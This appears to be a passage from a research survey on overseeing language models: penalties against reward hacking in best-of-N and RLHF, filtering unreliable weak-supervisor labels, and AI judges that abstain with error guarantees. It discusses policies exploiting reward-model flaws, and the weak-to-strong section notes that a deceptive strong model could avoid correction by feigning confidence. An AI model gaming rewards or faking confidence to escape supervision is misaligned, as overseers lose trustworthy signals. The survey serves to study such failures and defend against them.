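On GSM8K, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 by almost ten points. Accuracy falls 1.5 points from its peak in Yu and colleagues' results, although they describe it as rising with every increase in N. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model and picking the response with the smallest prediction error worked best. The right strength for the penalty therefore depends on how reliable the reward model is on the new task, and measuring that requires some known correct answers.

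### What the prediction error picks up

Yu and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and found that the choice of target mattered most. With a random network as the target, as in the original exploration method, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the reward model's features. This agrees with evidence from the Gaussian-process router and related methods that a familiarity score is only as good as the representation it uses. Deeper features also helped. On a subset of 100 problems, accuracy at the largest N rose from 77% with two layers to 84% with ten.

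Predictors that imitated the target more closely were worse detectors. Those with the same architecture as the reward model roughly halved the imitation error, but reached only 78.4% to 80.2% at the largest N, while simpler ones reached 81.3% to 82.2%. Yu and colleagues explain that a predictor can become good enough to reproduce the features of unfamiliar responses too, so its error no longer distinguishes them from familiar ones.

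Part of the gain on GSM8K comes from filtering out badly formatted answers, which is simpler than detecting bad reasoning. The prompt asked for the final number after a row of hash signs. In one example, the response the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a long, wrong solution that ignored this instruction. The penalty moved it down to 996th place, and a short, correct and properly formatted solution rose from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that most responses to the easier problems contain the right answer, and that the penalty on its own would at least filter out those in the wrong format, which a simple rule could do without a neural network.

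The penalty is also only an approximate measure of the reward model's uncertainty, because the predictor learns from the policy's typical responses as a proxy for the comparisons that trained the reward model. A large error therefore means that a response is unusual for this policy, whether or not the reward model's training data covered similar ones. The error matches the reward model's uncertainty only if the reward model is good at judging the policy's typical responses.

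### Disagreement between reward models

Before caution, most work on pessimism used ensembles, which are several reward models trained separately on the same task. The models should agree where the data determine the right score and differ elsewhere. Coste and colleagues (2023) compared taking the mean of the models' scores, taking the minimum, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues report that the last two methods, which are pessimistic, reduced reward hacking.

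Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 8 points and two give it 2. The mean is 6.8, the minimum is 2, and the mean minus half the variance is 3.6. If all ten models have learned to reward the same flaw and give the response 8 points, all three ways of combining the scores give 8. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles do share errors in this way, and concluded that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Running many large reward models is also expensive, and small ensembles estimate the variance badly. With five members, the standard error of the estimate is about 71% of the true variance.

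Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula. They treat the reward of a response as a random variable with distribution *p* and imagine an adversary who may replace *p* with a worse distribution, at a cost that increases with the distance from *p*. The worst expected reward, including that cost, is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A large β penalises the adversary's changes heavily, so the result approaches the mean. As β falls to zero, the result approaches the minimum. If *p* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the formula becomes μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance rule. For the ten models above, the exact formula and the variance rule both give 3.6 at β = 1. At β = 0.25, the exact formula gives 2.4, but the variance rule gives −6.0, which is lower than any model's score. Hahami and colleagues warn about such excess pessimism,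 but their paper is purely theoretical and doesn't test how much it harms a policy.

Like the variance rule, Caution subtracts a multiple of an uncertainty measure from a score. Its measure is prediction error, which does not estimate the spread of possible rewards, so someone has to tune λ to convert one into the other. A router needs only the order of the uncertainty values to be right, but a penalty is subtracted from the reward, so their size matters too. Hahami and colleagues therefore call for calibration, and note that the penalty is only as informative as the distribution used to compute it.

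### Intervals with a guarantee

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the size of the uncertainty accurately. Their reward model predicts quantiles for the score a response should receive, which divide the scale into slices of equal probability. On held-out examples with known scores, they count how many neighbouring slices it takes to include the true score 90% of the time. The same number of slices then gives an interval for each new response, and a wide interval indicates an unreliable score. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use errors on past cases to give guarantees about new ones.

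They use the width to correct GRPO, a common training method that compares several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response. In their illustration, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good answer scores 8, while a bloated one scores 20 and pulls the mean of the four responses up to 9. The bloated answer gets an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. Pan and colleagues multiply each advantage by

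$$w_i = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{signal}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise},i}}$$

where the noise variance comes from the width of the interval and the signal variance is what remains of the group's variance after subtracting the average noise. If the noise variance of the bloated answer is nine times the signal variance, its weight is 0.1. Unlike a penalty, this weight doesn't push the policy away from uncertain responses, but only weakens the pull towards them. The formula also keeps the ordinary group mean of 9, so training would still discourage the good answer.

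The reported experiments test only the reward model. On the half of the HelpSteer dataset with the narrowest intervals, it explained 54.3% of the variance in helpfulness ratings, compared with 52.7% for the best competing methods and 35.7% for an ordinary reward model on a random half. The abstract claims less reward hacking, but the paper reports no results from training a policy and leaves such tests to future work. The guarantee holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out examples. Optimisation changes that distribution, and Pan and colleagues warn that a severe shift could make the intervals unreliable.

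### A distance penalty during training

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained policies with their penalty. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector *s* before scoring it. The training objective favours vectors that predict human preferences and carry little other information about the response. This should discard features unrelated to preference. But if human raters prefer longer answers, length predicts their choices and can survive the compression.

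Miao and colleagues then measure how far a response lies from those that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. They use the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}$$

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the earlier vectors. The distance counts deviations in units of the normal spread in each direction, so a small step in a direction that rarely varies counts as large. During training, they subtract a multiple of *D* from the reward.

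Across four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking had much larger distances than other responses. Outliers in the internal space of an ordinary reward model didn't reliably indicate hacking, and Euclidean distance in InfoRM's space didn't clearly separate hacked responses from the rest.

GPT-4 also compared the finished policies. On helpfulness prompts, a Llama 2 policy trained with InfoRM and the penalty won 50.3% of comparisons with a policy trained on a variance-penalised ensemble, and lost 15.9%. Most of this advantage came from the reward model, since the full method won only 28.2% of comparisons with InfoRM alone and lost 24.2%. The penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still got worse late in training. On those prompts, the full method won 39.2% of comparisons with InfoRM alone and lost 16.3%.

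These figures depend heavily on GPT-4, which identified hacked responses from a list of known symptoms such as excessive caution and repetition. If GPT-4 shares the reward model's bias towards a flaw, responses with that flaw would count as wins and not be labelled as hacked. Miao and colleagues also propose using the share of statistical outliers as an alarm for stopping training early. That share rose sharply when a policy trained with an ordinary reward model began to degrade, and it stayed low under the penalty. But the penalty directly reduces the distance that the alarm measures, so the alarm could miss a flaw that leaves the distance small.

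### Whether a penalty only moves the search

This suggests a general objection to uncertainty penalties. Training with a penalty still optimises the policy for the highest adjusted score, so the policy will end up exploiting reward model errors that the uncertainty signal misses. For example, when all members of an ensemble make the same error, the variance penalty does not lower the score.

Defenders can reply that the missed errors are rarer and take more optimisation to find. In the best-of-N example, a signal that catches 90% of the bad responses leaves one bad response in 10,000. With 512 samples, the chance of a bad answer falls from 40% to 5%, and it takes 5,120 samples to bring it back to 40%. A developer who stops at 512 therefore gains a lot from an imperfect signal. The results for caution fit this reply, since the penalty slowed the decline in accuracy but didn't stop it. Between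 its peak and N = 512, accuracy on BigBench-Hard fell by 7.5 points with the penalty and by 15.6 without it.

The reply is much weaker for reinforcement learning. At β = 0.1, every 0.23 points of extra score makes a response ten times more likely relative to the others. If the reward model overrates an undetected flawed response by another quarter of a point, that therefore cancels the benefit of catching nine errors in ten. The policy also changes as it learns, so its samples can drift away from the responses a developer used to fit the signal. Best-of-N changes only which response is selected and leaves the policy fixed, so Yu and colleagues' results are weak evidence about training.

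A stronger penalty also has a drawback, because some unusual responses are unusually good. On GSM8K, accuracy at N = 512 fell from 81.0% at the best setting to 79.8% when responses were chosen using the penalty alone. A policy must produce some responses that look unfamiliar to outperform the examples it started from.

The alternative is to collect new labels on the kinds of responses the policy is moving towards. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on an imperfect reward by two quantities. One is the reward's remaining error on the labelled responses, and the other measures how well those responses cover the policies between the one that training produces and the one that the true reward would produce. More labels reduce the error, but poor coverage can make the bound arbitrarily large, so the labels have to come from responses that an optimised policy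 would give. The result assumes that someone can supply the true reward for each labelled response, which a developer with only a weak supervisor may not be able to do.

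## Separating reliable from unreliable labels in weak-to-strong training

A developer who can't get true labels can still train a strong model on a weak supervisor's labels and hope that it outperforms the supervisor. The supervisor usually labels a fixed set of inputs before training starts, so the strong model can't search for responses that the supervisor overrates, the way a policy does in reinforcement learning. Removing or replacing the worst labels would make the strong model less likely to learn the supervisor's mistakes, but the developer has to find those labels without knowing the right answers.

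### Training a strong model on weak labels

Burns and colleagues proposed this kind of training as a way to study how humans might supervise systems more capable than themselves. They fine-tuned a small language model on true labels and used it as the weak supervisor to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those weak labels. To find out how well the large model could have done, they also fine-tuned it on true labels, and called the result the ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

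$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

If the weak supervisor scores 60% on a test set, the ceiling is 90%, and the model trained on the supervisor's labels scores 75%, that model has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

A strong model can surpass its supervisor because it learned much of what the task requires during pretraining, so the labels only need to bring out that knowledge. When trained on labels from a supervisor about as capable as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two on language benchmarks. An extra training term that strengthened GPT-4's confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for reward modelling, where the models had to predict which ChatGPT responses people prefer.

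Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may be easier than the real problem. The pretraining data include text by people who can do the tasks tested, but no such text would exist for superhuman abilities. A future model may also represent human judgements in detail, which would make human errors easier to imitate than a small model's errors.

### Easy and hard patterns

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) ask which inputs allow the strong model to surpass its supervisor. They distinguish easy patterns, which both models can use, from hard patterns, which only the strong model can use. If the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, the word "superb" is an easy pattern, while "I never once checked my watch" is a hard one because the reader has to infer that the film was gripping.

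A review is an overlap point if it contains both an easy pattern, such as the word "superb", and a hard one, such as a remark about not checking one's watch. The weak model labels it "positive" because of "superb", and the strong model can learn from this label that not checking one's watch is praise. The strong model can then classify a hard-only review, which contains only the remark about the watch. An easy-only review also gets a reliable label, but the strong model learns nothing about the hard pattern from it. The overlap density is the share of inputs that contain both patterns.

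The weak model has a low error rate ε₁ on inputs that contain an easy pattern and a much higher rate ε₂ on inputs that contain only a hard pattern. For simplicity, Shin and colleagues omit inputs with neither pattern from their analysis.

### Detecting the groups

In practice, nobody knows which patterns an input contains. The detection algorithm sorts the inputs by the weak model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. It then applies change-point detection, which looks for where the statistical properties of a sequence shift. If the sorted values are 0.50, 0.52, 0.53, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93, the break lies between 0.53 and 0.88. The algorithm classifies the inputs below the break as hard-only.

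It then looks for overlap points among the remaining inputs by comparing each input *x* with the set *H* of hard-only inputs:

$$s(x) = \max_{h \in H} |x^\top h|$$

Suppose the first coordinate of a vector measures the easy pattern and the second the hard one. A hard-only input (0, 3) has an inner product of 0 with the easy-only input (2, 0), but of 9 with the overlap point (2, 3). A second change point in the sorted scores separates the easy-only inputs from the overlap points. The language-model experiments used a version of this score that ignores vector length, and took the vectors from a network's last layer.

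Only the first step separates reliable labels from unreliable ones. Suppose the weak model labels 1,000 inputs, with 5% error on the 700 that contain an easy pattern and 50% error on the 300 that contain only a hard one. It makes 35 + 150 = 185 errors, a rate of 18.5%. A detector that drops 80% of the hard-only inputs and 10% of the others leaves 60 hard-only inputs with about 30 errors and 630 others with about 31.5. The error rate among the remaining 690 labels is about 8.9%.

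If the 50% error is random, dropping the hard-only labels loses nothing, because they contain no information about the right answer. The filter still misses 60 hard-only inputs, which account for almost half of the remaining errors.

### From overlap points to hard-only inputs

After filtering, the strong model has few labels on hard-only inputs and must extend what it learned from the overlap points to those inputs. Shin and colleagues use an expansion condition from *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) to analyse when this works. The condition requires a definition of which inputs are neighbours, such as texts that paraphrase each other or inputs with similar internal representations.

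Let *B* be the overlap points that the weak model labels correctly and *A* the hard-only inputs that it labels wrongly, both from the same true class. The data satisfy (*c*, *q*)-expansion if every subset *U* of *B* that makes up more than a fraction *q* of *B* has enough neighbours in *A*:

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

Here 𝒩(*U*) is the set of all neighbours of *U*. If *c* = 0.8, the neighbours of any half of the correctly labelled overlap points include more than 40% of the wrongly labelled hard-only inputs.

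The theorem concerns a strong model that usually gives neighbouring inputs the same label, a property called robustness. If this model also agrees with the correct labels on overlap points, it has to carry those labels over to the neighbouring hard-only inputs, and so overrule the weak model's errors there. Its true error on hard-only inputs is at most

$$d_H + \varepsilon_2 - 2c\,\varepsilon_2\,(1 - d_O - \rho)$$

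where *d_H* is how often it disagrees with the weak labels on hard-only inputs, *d_O* is how often it disagrees with the correct labels on overlap points, and ρ is the share of those overlap points where it isn't robust. Suppose ε₂ is 40%, *c* is 0.8, and *d_O* and ρ are both 5%. The strong model then corrects at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the weak model's errors. If it corrects exactly that many and changes no other labels, *d_H* is 28.8% and the bound is 11.2%.

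A second theorem applies more directly to dropped labels because it covers hard-only inputs that have no weak label. If a robust model were wrong on many of these inputs, it would also be wrong on their overlap neighbours, where it would contradict correct labels. With 5% disagreement on overlap points, ε₁ = 5%, *c* = 0.8 and *q* no larger than 6.6%, the model's error on the unlabelled inputs is at most about 6.6% plus the share of those inputs on which it isn't robust.

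A developer could not easily check these conditions, because measuring *c* in the first theorem requires knowing which weak labels are wrong. The bounds also contain no term for the number of overlap points. The case for overlap density is a separate, informal argument that the strong model can learn a hard pattern only from overlap points, so it needs enough of them.

### Does overlap explain the gains?

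In their main experiments, Shin and colleagues used a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise Llama 3 8B on 19 datasets. They applied their detector and then built training sets of equal size in which the share of detected overlap points ranged from none to all. Accuracy generally rose with that share, but the pattern varied between datasets. When overlap points were scarce or detection was very noisy, the strong model did worse than its supervisor. With a moderate number of overlap points, it did about as well or slightly better, and with many it approached the accuracy of a model trained on true labels. They found the same three regimes on nine datasets where the weak supervisor was a statistical model that combined several rough sources of labels.

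On Amazon product reviews, the algorithm classed 77% of inputs as overlap points and 8% as hard-only. On PAWS, a test of whether two sentences that use nearly the same words have the same meaning, it classed 13% as overlap points and 51% as hard-only.

These experiments don't fully separate the effect of overlap from that of label quality. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a plausible continuation, the algorithm classed 2,957 of the 3,456 non-overlap inputs as hard-only. Replacing non-overlap inputs with overlap points therefore also removes labels that are mostly unreliable, which could raise accuracy even if the strong model learned nothing extra from the overlap.

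Simulated data give better evidence because the true groups are known. Adding easy-only points, whose labels are reliable, did not improve accuracy on hard-only inputs, but adding overlap points did. When the simulated detector made errors, mistaking hard-only inputs for overlap points did serious damage, but mistaking easy-only inputs for overlap points did little harm until the easy-only inputs made up about 30% of the selection.

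Shin and colleagues also use the detector to decide where to collect more data. Their algorithm samples from several sources and increasingly favours the one with the most detected overlap, while still trying sources it has sampled little. On some datasets this gave better results than sampling at random. However, they used the same detector to divide the data into a source with 90% overlap and one with 10%, so the test was easier than finding overlap in independently assembled sources.

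### When the weak model is confidently wrong

The method assumes that the weak model is less confident where it lacks the features it needs. This holds by construction in the theory, where a hard-only input has zeros in place of the easy features. The weak model therefore outputs σ(0) = 0.5, the lowest possible confidence with two classes, and a threshold at 0.5 finds every such input.

The assumption fails if the zeros are replaced by random noise, as in the statistical model that Shin and colleagues use to analyse the second step, because the weak model responds to the noise. If its logit then has a standard deviation of 2, about 32% of hard-only inputs get a confidence above 88%, although its labels for them are right only half the time. Real networks can also be confident without relevant features, as when the digit classifier returned 91% confidence on random noise.

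A misleading easy pattern is worse than noise. Suppose a weak model decides whether two sentences have the same meaning by counting shared words. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have exactly the same words, so the model will confidently mislabel them. The theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that weak labels are reliable wherever an easy pattern is present and that ε₂ is at most 50%.

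Suppose that 100 of the 300 hard-only inputs in the earlier example contain a misleading pattern, and that the weak model is confident about them but wrong on 90%. It now makes 225 errors on the 1,000 inputs. The detector still drops 80% of the other 200 hard-only inputs, but it treats the misleading ones like easy inputs and drops only 10% of them. That leaves 760 labels with about 132.5 errors, or 17.4%, almost twice the error rate without misleading patterns. Of these errors, 81 come from the misleading inputs and follow the same rule, so the strong model can learn that rule and repeat the mistakes.

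Low confidence can also result from ambiguity in the input. The algorithm classed 55% of a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses as hard-only. Some of those comparisons may be hard for the weak model, but in others the two responses may be about equally good. If the inputs classed as hard-only are ambiguous, similarity to them doesn't indicate that an input contains hard patterns, and the second step will select the wrong inputs.

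Even if the filter only partly separates wrong labels from right ones, the labels it keeps are more accurate on average. However, they still include the errors that the weak supervisor made with high confidence.

### Using the strong model's own answers

Another option is to estimate whether the strong model needs the weak label. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) have the strong model answer questions from ARC, a set of science exam questions with known answers. They then train it to predict which of its answers are right. They call this prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know".

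On a new task, the method replaces the weak label with the strong model's own answer whenever P(IK) is above 0.8. Otherwise, the new label is 90% the weak label and 10% an average of the labels of similar questions, with the most similar questions weighted most. In both experiments below, the strong model was Qwen-14B, an open language model from Alibaba. The "best alternative" is the highest score among five other training methods that use every weak label.

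| Accuracy (%) | Weak supervisor | Trained on weak labels | Best alternative | Selective method | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-2 as supervisor** | | | | | |
| SciQ (science) | 64.7 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (reading) | 64.9 | 65.9 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (common sense) | 67.2 | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| **Qwen-1.8B as supervisor** | | | | | |
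| SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 89.6 | 90.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 83.9 | 89.7 |

The selective method scored highest throughout, but it had the advantage of learning from true ARC answers. Lang and colleagues tested a version with Qwen-1.8B that used the ARC answers in training but didn't select any labels. This version reached 90.0% on SciQ, so most of the improvement over ordinary training on weak labels didn't depend on selection. Selecting and adjusting labels added about 0.6 points on SciQ, 0.8 on BoolQ and 1.6 on CosmosQA.

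P(IK) also became less reliable on tasks unlike ARC. Its AUROC for predicting whether the strong model's answers were right was 89.3% on SciQ and 79.0% on BoolQ, but 47.7% on the school-level mathematics problems of GSM8K, slightly worse than guessing. Even a classifier trained on GSM8K reached only 69.3%. Lang and colleagues describe the transfer between tasks as decent overall, but it failed on hard and unfamiliar tasks, where a developer most needs the signal.

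The selection rule also ignores how reliable the weak label is. If P(IK) is 82% on questions that the weak supervisor gets right 95% of the time, the rule replaces the weak label with a less reliable one.

A more basic objection is that the method lets the supervised model decide when supervision applies. A strong model that is sincerely confident but wrong would train on its own errors, and a deceptive one could avoid correction by appearing to know the answer. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that deception may make the classifier less reliable. The developer has some protection, because P(IK) is trained on known answers and can be tested on more of them. But the developer can't run this test on questions that nobody can answer reliably, and so has to assume that P(IK) transfers to them.

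Burns and colleagues' confidence term also gives weight to the strong model's predictions without first estimating whether they are right. When GPT-2 supervised Qwen-14B on BoolQ, that term lowered accuracy to 62.2%, below the supervisor's 64.9%. Trusting the strong model selectively is therefore better than trusting it everywhere, even though its estimate of where it is right is imperfect.

### Choosing among supervisors on unfamiliar data

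A weak supervisor may also have to label data unlike its training data, as when a radiologist reads scans from a new machine. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) simulated this by training a supervisor on ordinary photographs and having it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and frost. The strong model ended up less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19.

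RAVEN uses several weak models and learns how much to trust each one. In the basic version, the weak models differ only in the random choices made during training. The strong model first trains on inputs where all the weak models agree, with each weak model weighted equally. Training then alternates between fitting the strong model to the weighted average of the weak labels and adjusting the weights to favour the weak models that best match the strong model's predictions.

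The table shows the results with three weak models. The first three tasks use images, and the last is to predict how many stars a customer gave a product.

| Accuracy (%) | Weak model | Trained on one weak model | Trained on equal-weight average | RAVEN | Trained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 43.8 | 46.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
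| Satellite images from later years | 26.2 | 25.7 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
| Amazon reviews by new customers | 66.3 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

On the image tasks, RAVEN recovered 16.1% of the gap, compared with 10.4% for equal weights, which Jeon and colleagues report as a 55% improvement. Results on the tissue slides varied by about three points between runs, so the 1.5-point lead there is weak evidence. On the Amazon reviews, RAVEN recovered 86% of a smaller gap.

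The most accurate weak model usually ended up with the highest weight, although the training used no true labels. Jeon and colleagues explain this by assuming that the weak models' average prediction resembles that of the best one. The strong model learns the average, so the best weak model matches the strong model most closely and its weight rises.

The same mechanism can work against a weak model that is right when the others are wrong. Suppose two of three weak models make the same mistake on a group of inputs and the third labels them correctly. A strong model that has learned their average gives the wrong class a probability of about two-thirds. The loss on a weak label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the strong model gives it, so the loss is 0.41 on the wrong labels and 1.10 on the correct one. On these inputs, the method therefore shifts weight away from the only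 correct weak model. Shared errors can make this method fail, just as they can with an ensemble of reward models.

RAVEN gives each weak model one weight for all inputs, so it can't account for a model that is reliable on only some kinds of input. Jeon and colleagues also tried separate weights for each input, but these gave worse results, which they attribute to the difficulty of optimising so many weights. Agreement among the weak models varies by input, but using it as a filter helped little. On the image tasks, the strong model's average accuracy was 50.1% when it trained only on inputs where all the weak models agreed, compared with 49.8% when it trained on every input with equal weights.

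## AI judges that abstain under a statistical guarantee

Filtering by confidence can make the accepted verdicts more accurate, but the developer still doesn't know how accurate they are. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested this on conversations from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two chatbots. They wanted at least 85% of the accepted verdicts to match human preferences, so they kept GPT-4's verdict whenever its confidence was at least 85%. This rule accepted 95.2% of the comparisons but met the target in only one of 1,000 random splits of the data.

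A developer could instead tune the threshold on labelled comparisons, lowering it as long as the sample's error rate stays under 15%. With GPT-4, this met the target in 54.4% of splits. A sample's error rate is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it, so a threshold tuned to the limit fails about half the time. Jung and colleagues add a safety margin and let the developer choose how small the chance of failure should be.

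### An upper bound on the error rate

The developer sets a limit α on the selective risk and an acceptable probability δ of missing it. People label a calibration set, which is a random sample of the inputs that the judge will meet. Suppose the judge's confidence passes a given threshold on *m* of these inputs, and *w* of the accepted verdicts are wrong. The Clopper–Pearson bound, a method from 1934, is the highest error rate at which so few errors would still have a probability of at least δ:

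$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(m,R) \le w) \ge \delta\}$$

Here Bin(*m*, *R*) is the number of errors in *m* independent verdicts, each wrong with probability *R*. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true error rate exceeds *R*⁺ for at most a fraction δ of possible calibration sets.

If the sample contains no errors, the probability in the formula is (1 − *R*)ᵐ. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence then takes 59 accepted items, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 4.8% and 0.95⁵⁸ is 5.1%. A limit of 1% takes 299 items. For the 5% limit, a sample with one error must contain 93 accepted items, and a sample with two errors must contain 124. If 4% of the accepted verdicts in the sample are wrong, the 5% limit takes more than 1,300 items. Rejected items don't count, so a developer whose judge accepts a fifth of its inputs needs about 295 labeled inputs to get 59 accepted ones.

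The calculation assumes that the items are independent. Suppose a calibration set consists of six questions, each reworded ten times, and the judge makes no errors. If the judge treats all rewordings of a question alike, the 60 items provide only as much evidence as six independent ones, for which the bound on the error rate is 39%.

The developer also has to find a threshold that passes. Jung and colleagues start with the strictest threshold, lower it step by step, and stop when the bound first exceeds α. This procedure can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above α only if the first such threshold it tests passes, and the chance of that is at most δ. It therefore needs no correction for the number of thresholds tested. But the strictest threshold must accept enough items to pass, or the search ends immediately.

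### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

The guarantee holds for any confidence score, even a bad one, but a bad score makes the judge abstain on most inputs. Jung and colleagues improve the score by simulating several human annotators. They prompt the judge five times, each time with five example comparisons labelled by a different person, and average the probabilities it assigns to each of the two answers. The higher average is the confidence score.

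On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons, this raised GPT-4's AUROC for detecting errors from 0.642 to 0.723. Examples with random labels still gave 0.705, so most of that gain came from averaging over several prompts. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of online posts, the AUROC rose from 0.731 to 0.755, while random labels gave only 0.734.

To save money, the method starts with a small model, Mistral-7B, passes its low-confidence comparisons to GPT-3.5, and passes what remains to GPT-4. Each judge has its own confidence threshold, calibrated on the comparisons on which the earlier judges abstained. The overall error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it stays below α if all three do. Allowing each judge's error bound to fail with probability at most δ/3 keeps the probability that any of them fails at or below δ.

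With δ set to 10%, the cascade should meet its target for agreement with humans in at least 90% of splits. On TL;DR, it met a 90% target in 90.8% of splits and accepted 55.7% of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, it met an 85% target in 91.0% of splits and accepted 63.2% of comparisons, and GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the accepted verdicts. People also tended to agree less with each other on the comparisons the cascade rejected.

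Weak judges can do surprisingly well when they are allowed to abstain. GPT-4 agreed with humans on 77.8% of Chatbot Arena comparisons when it judged all of them. A cascade without GPT-4, using a single simulated annotator, accepted 68.3% of the comparisons and agreed with humans on 80.3% of those, at about an eighth of the cost. In the standard cascade, using five simulated annotators instead of one raised acceptance only from 60.9% to 63.2%, and the cost was 2.8 times that of asking GPT-4 once about every comparison.

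### Judging each pair in both orders

A judge may also be confident for the wrong reason, such as a preference for whichever response comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities. Suppose the judge gives response A a 95% chance of being better when A comes first, but only 15% when it comes second. Either order alone would give a confident verdict, but the 55% average shows almost no preference between the responses themselves. Across four judges and three benchmarks, averaging raised the AUROC by 0.001 to 0.073 compared with the judge's ordinary probability.

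SCOPE also uses a weaker guarantee, which needs fewer labels. Each correct accepted verdict in the calibration set adds −α to a total, and each wrong one adds 1 − α. A threshold passes if the total is −1 or lower. When α is 5%, 20 accepted verdicts without an error are enough, compared with 59 under Clopper–Pearson. But the guarantee is only that the error rate is at most α on average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn, so the error rate can exceed α with the one set the developer has.

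With a limit of 10%, the average error rate in the tests was between 9.7% and 9.9%. An average so close to the limit suggests that many individual splits exceeded it. The acceptance rate ranged from 24.6% for the smallest judge on one benchmark to 98.3% for a larger judge on another.

### Searching the web before abstaining

These methods compare two responses and measure agreement with human preferences. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to factual questions, where the judge must decide whether an answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. An uncertain judge may just lack a fact, so the method lets it look for evidence before it abstains.

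The calibration set consists of questions, answers from the model under evaluation, and labels marking each answer right or wrong. The judge first replies "True" or "False" from memory. Its uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities of the two replies, which is highest when they are equal. If the uncertainty is at or below a first threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise it searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the prompt, and has the judge decide again. It accepts the second verdict if the new uncertainty is at or below a second threshold, and abstains if not.

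To calibrate the system, the developer runs both stages on every labelled item, then counts the accepted verdicts and how many of them are wrong for each pair of thresholds. The developer then chooses the pair that accepts the most items from those whose Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α.

Badshah and colleagues took 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and split them at random 100 times, using half for calibration each time. TriviaQA and NQ-Open contain general-knowledge questions, PopQA asks about entities, many of them obscure, and HotpotQA requires combining several facts. The table shows the average acceptance rate when the judges assessed answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with the error rate among accepted verdicts in brackets.

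| Judge | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error limit 10%** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% (8%) | 3% (5%) | 1% (1%) | 4% (5%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% (8%) | 2% (5%) | 87% (9%) | 4% (5%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 78% (9%) | 5% (5%) | 89% (9%) | 26% (8%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% (9%) | 20% (9%) | 88% (9%) | 30% (8%) |
| **Error limit 20%** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 91% (18%) | 14% (17%) | 100% (16%) | 14% (15%) |
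| Qwen3-8B | 100% (16%) | 82% (18%) | 100% (12%) | 74% (18%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 100% (14%) | 81% (18%) | 100% (12%) | 86% (18%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% (18%) | 83% (18%) | 100% (13%) | 85% (18%) |

The average error rate stayed within the limit in every case, and harder questions led to more abstention. With a limit of 5%, no judge accepted more than 21% of answers on any dataset. The lowest error rates probably include splits in which the system accepted nothing, so they don't show that the few accepted verdicts were especially good.

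The same judges also assessed answers from Llama-3.1-70B. This test is closer to weak supervision because the judges are much smaller than the model they evaluate. At a limit of 20%, the best judge accepted 51% of answers on NQ-Open and 53% on HotpotQA, down from 83% and 86%.

The second stage greatly increased acceptance. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model, and a limit of 20%, acceptance on HotpotQA was 5% from memory alone and 74% with the search. Badshah and colleagues attribute the gain to the retrieved evidence, but their comparison suggests that much of it came from the new prompt, because acceptance was 57% when they used that prompt without any search results. On TriviaQA, acceptance was 59% from memory, 83% with the new prompt but no search results, and 100% with the results.

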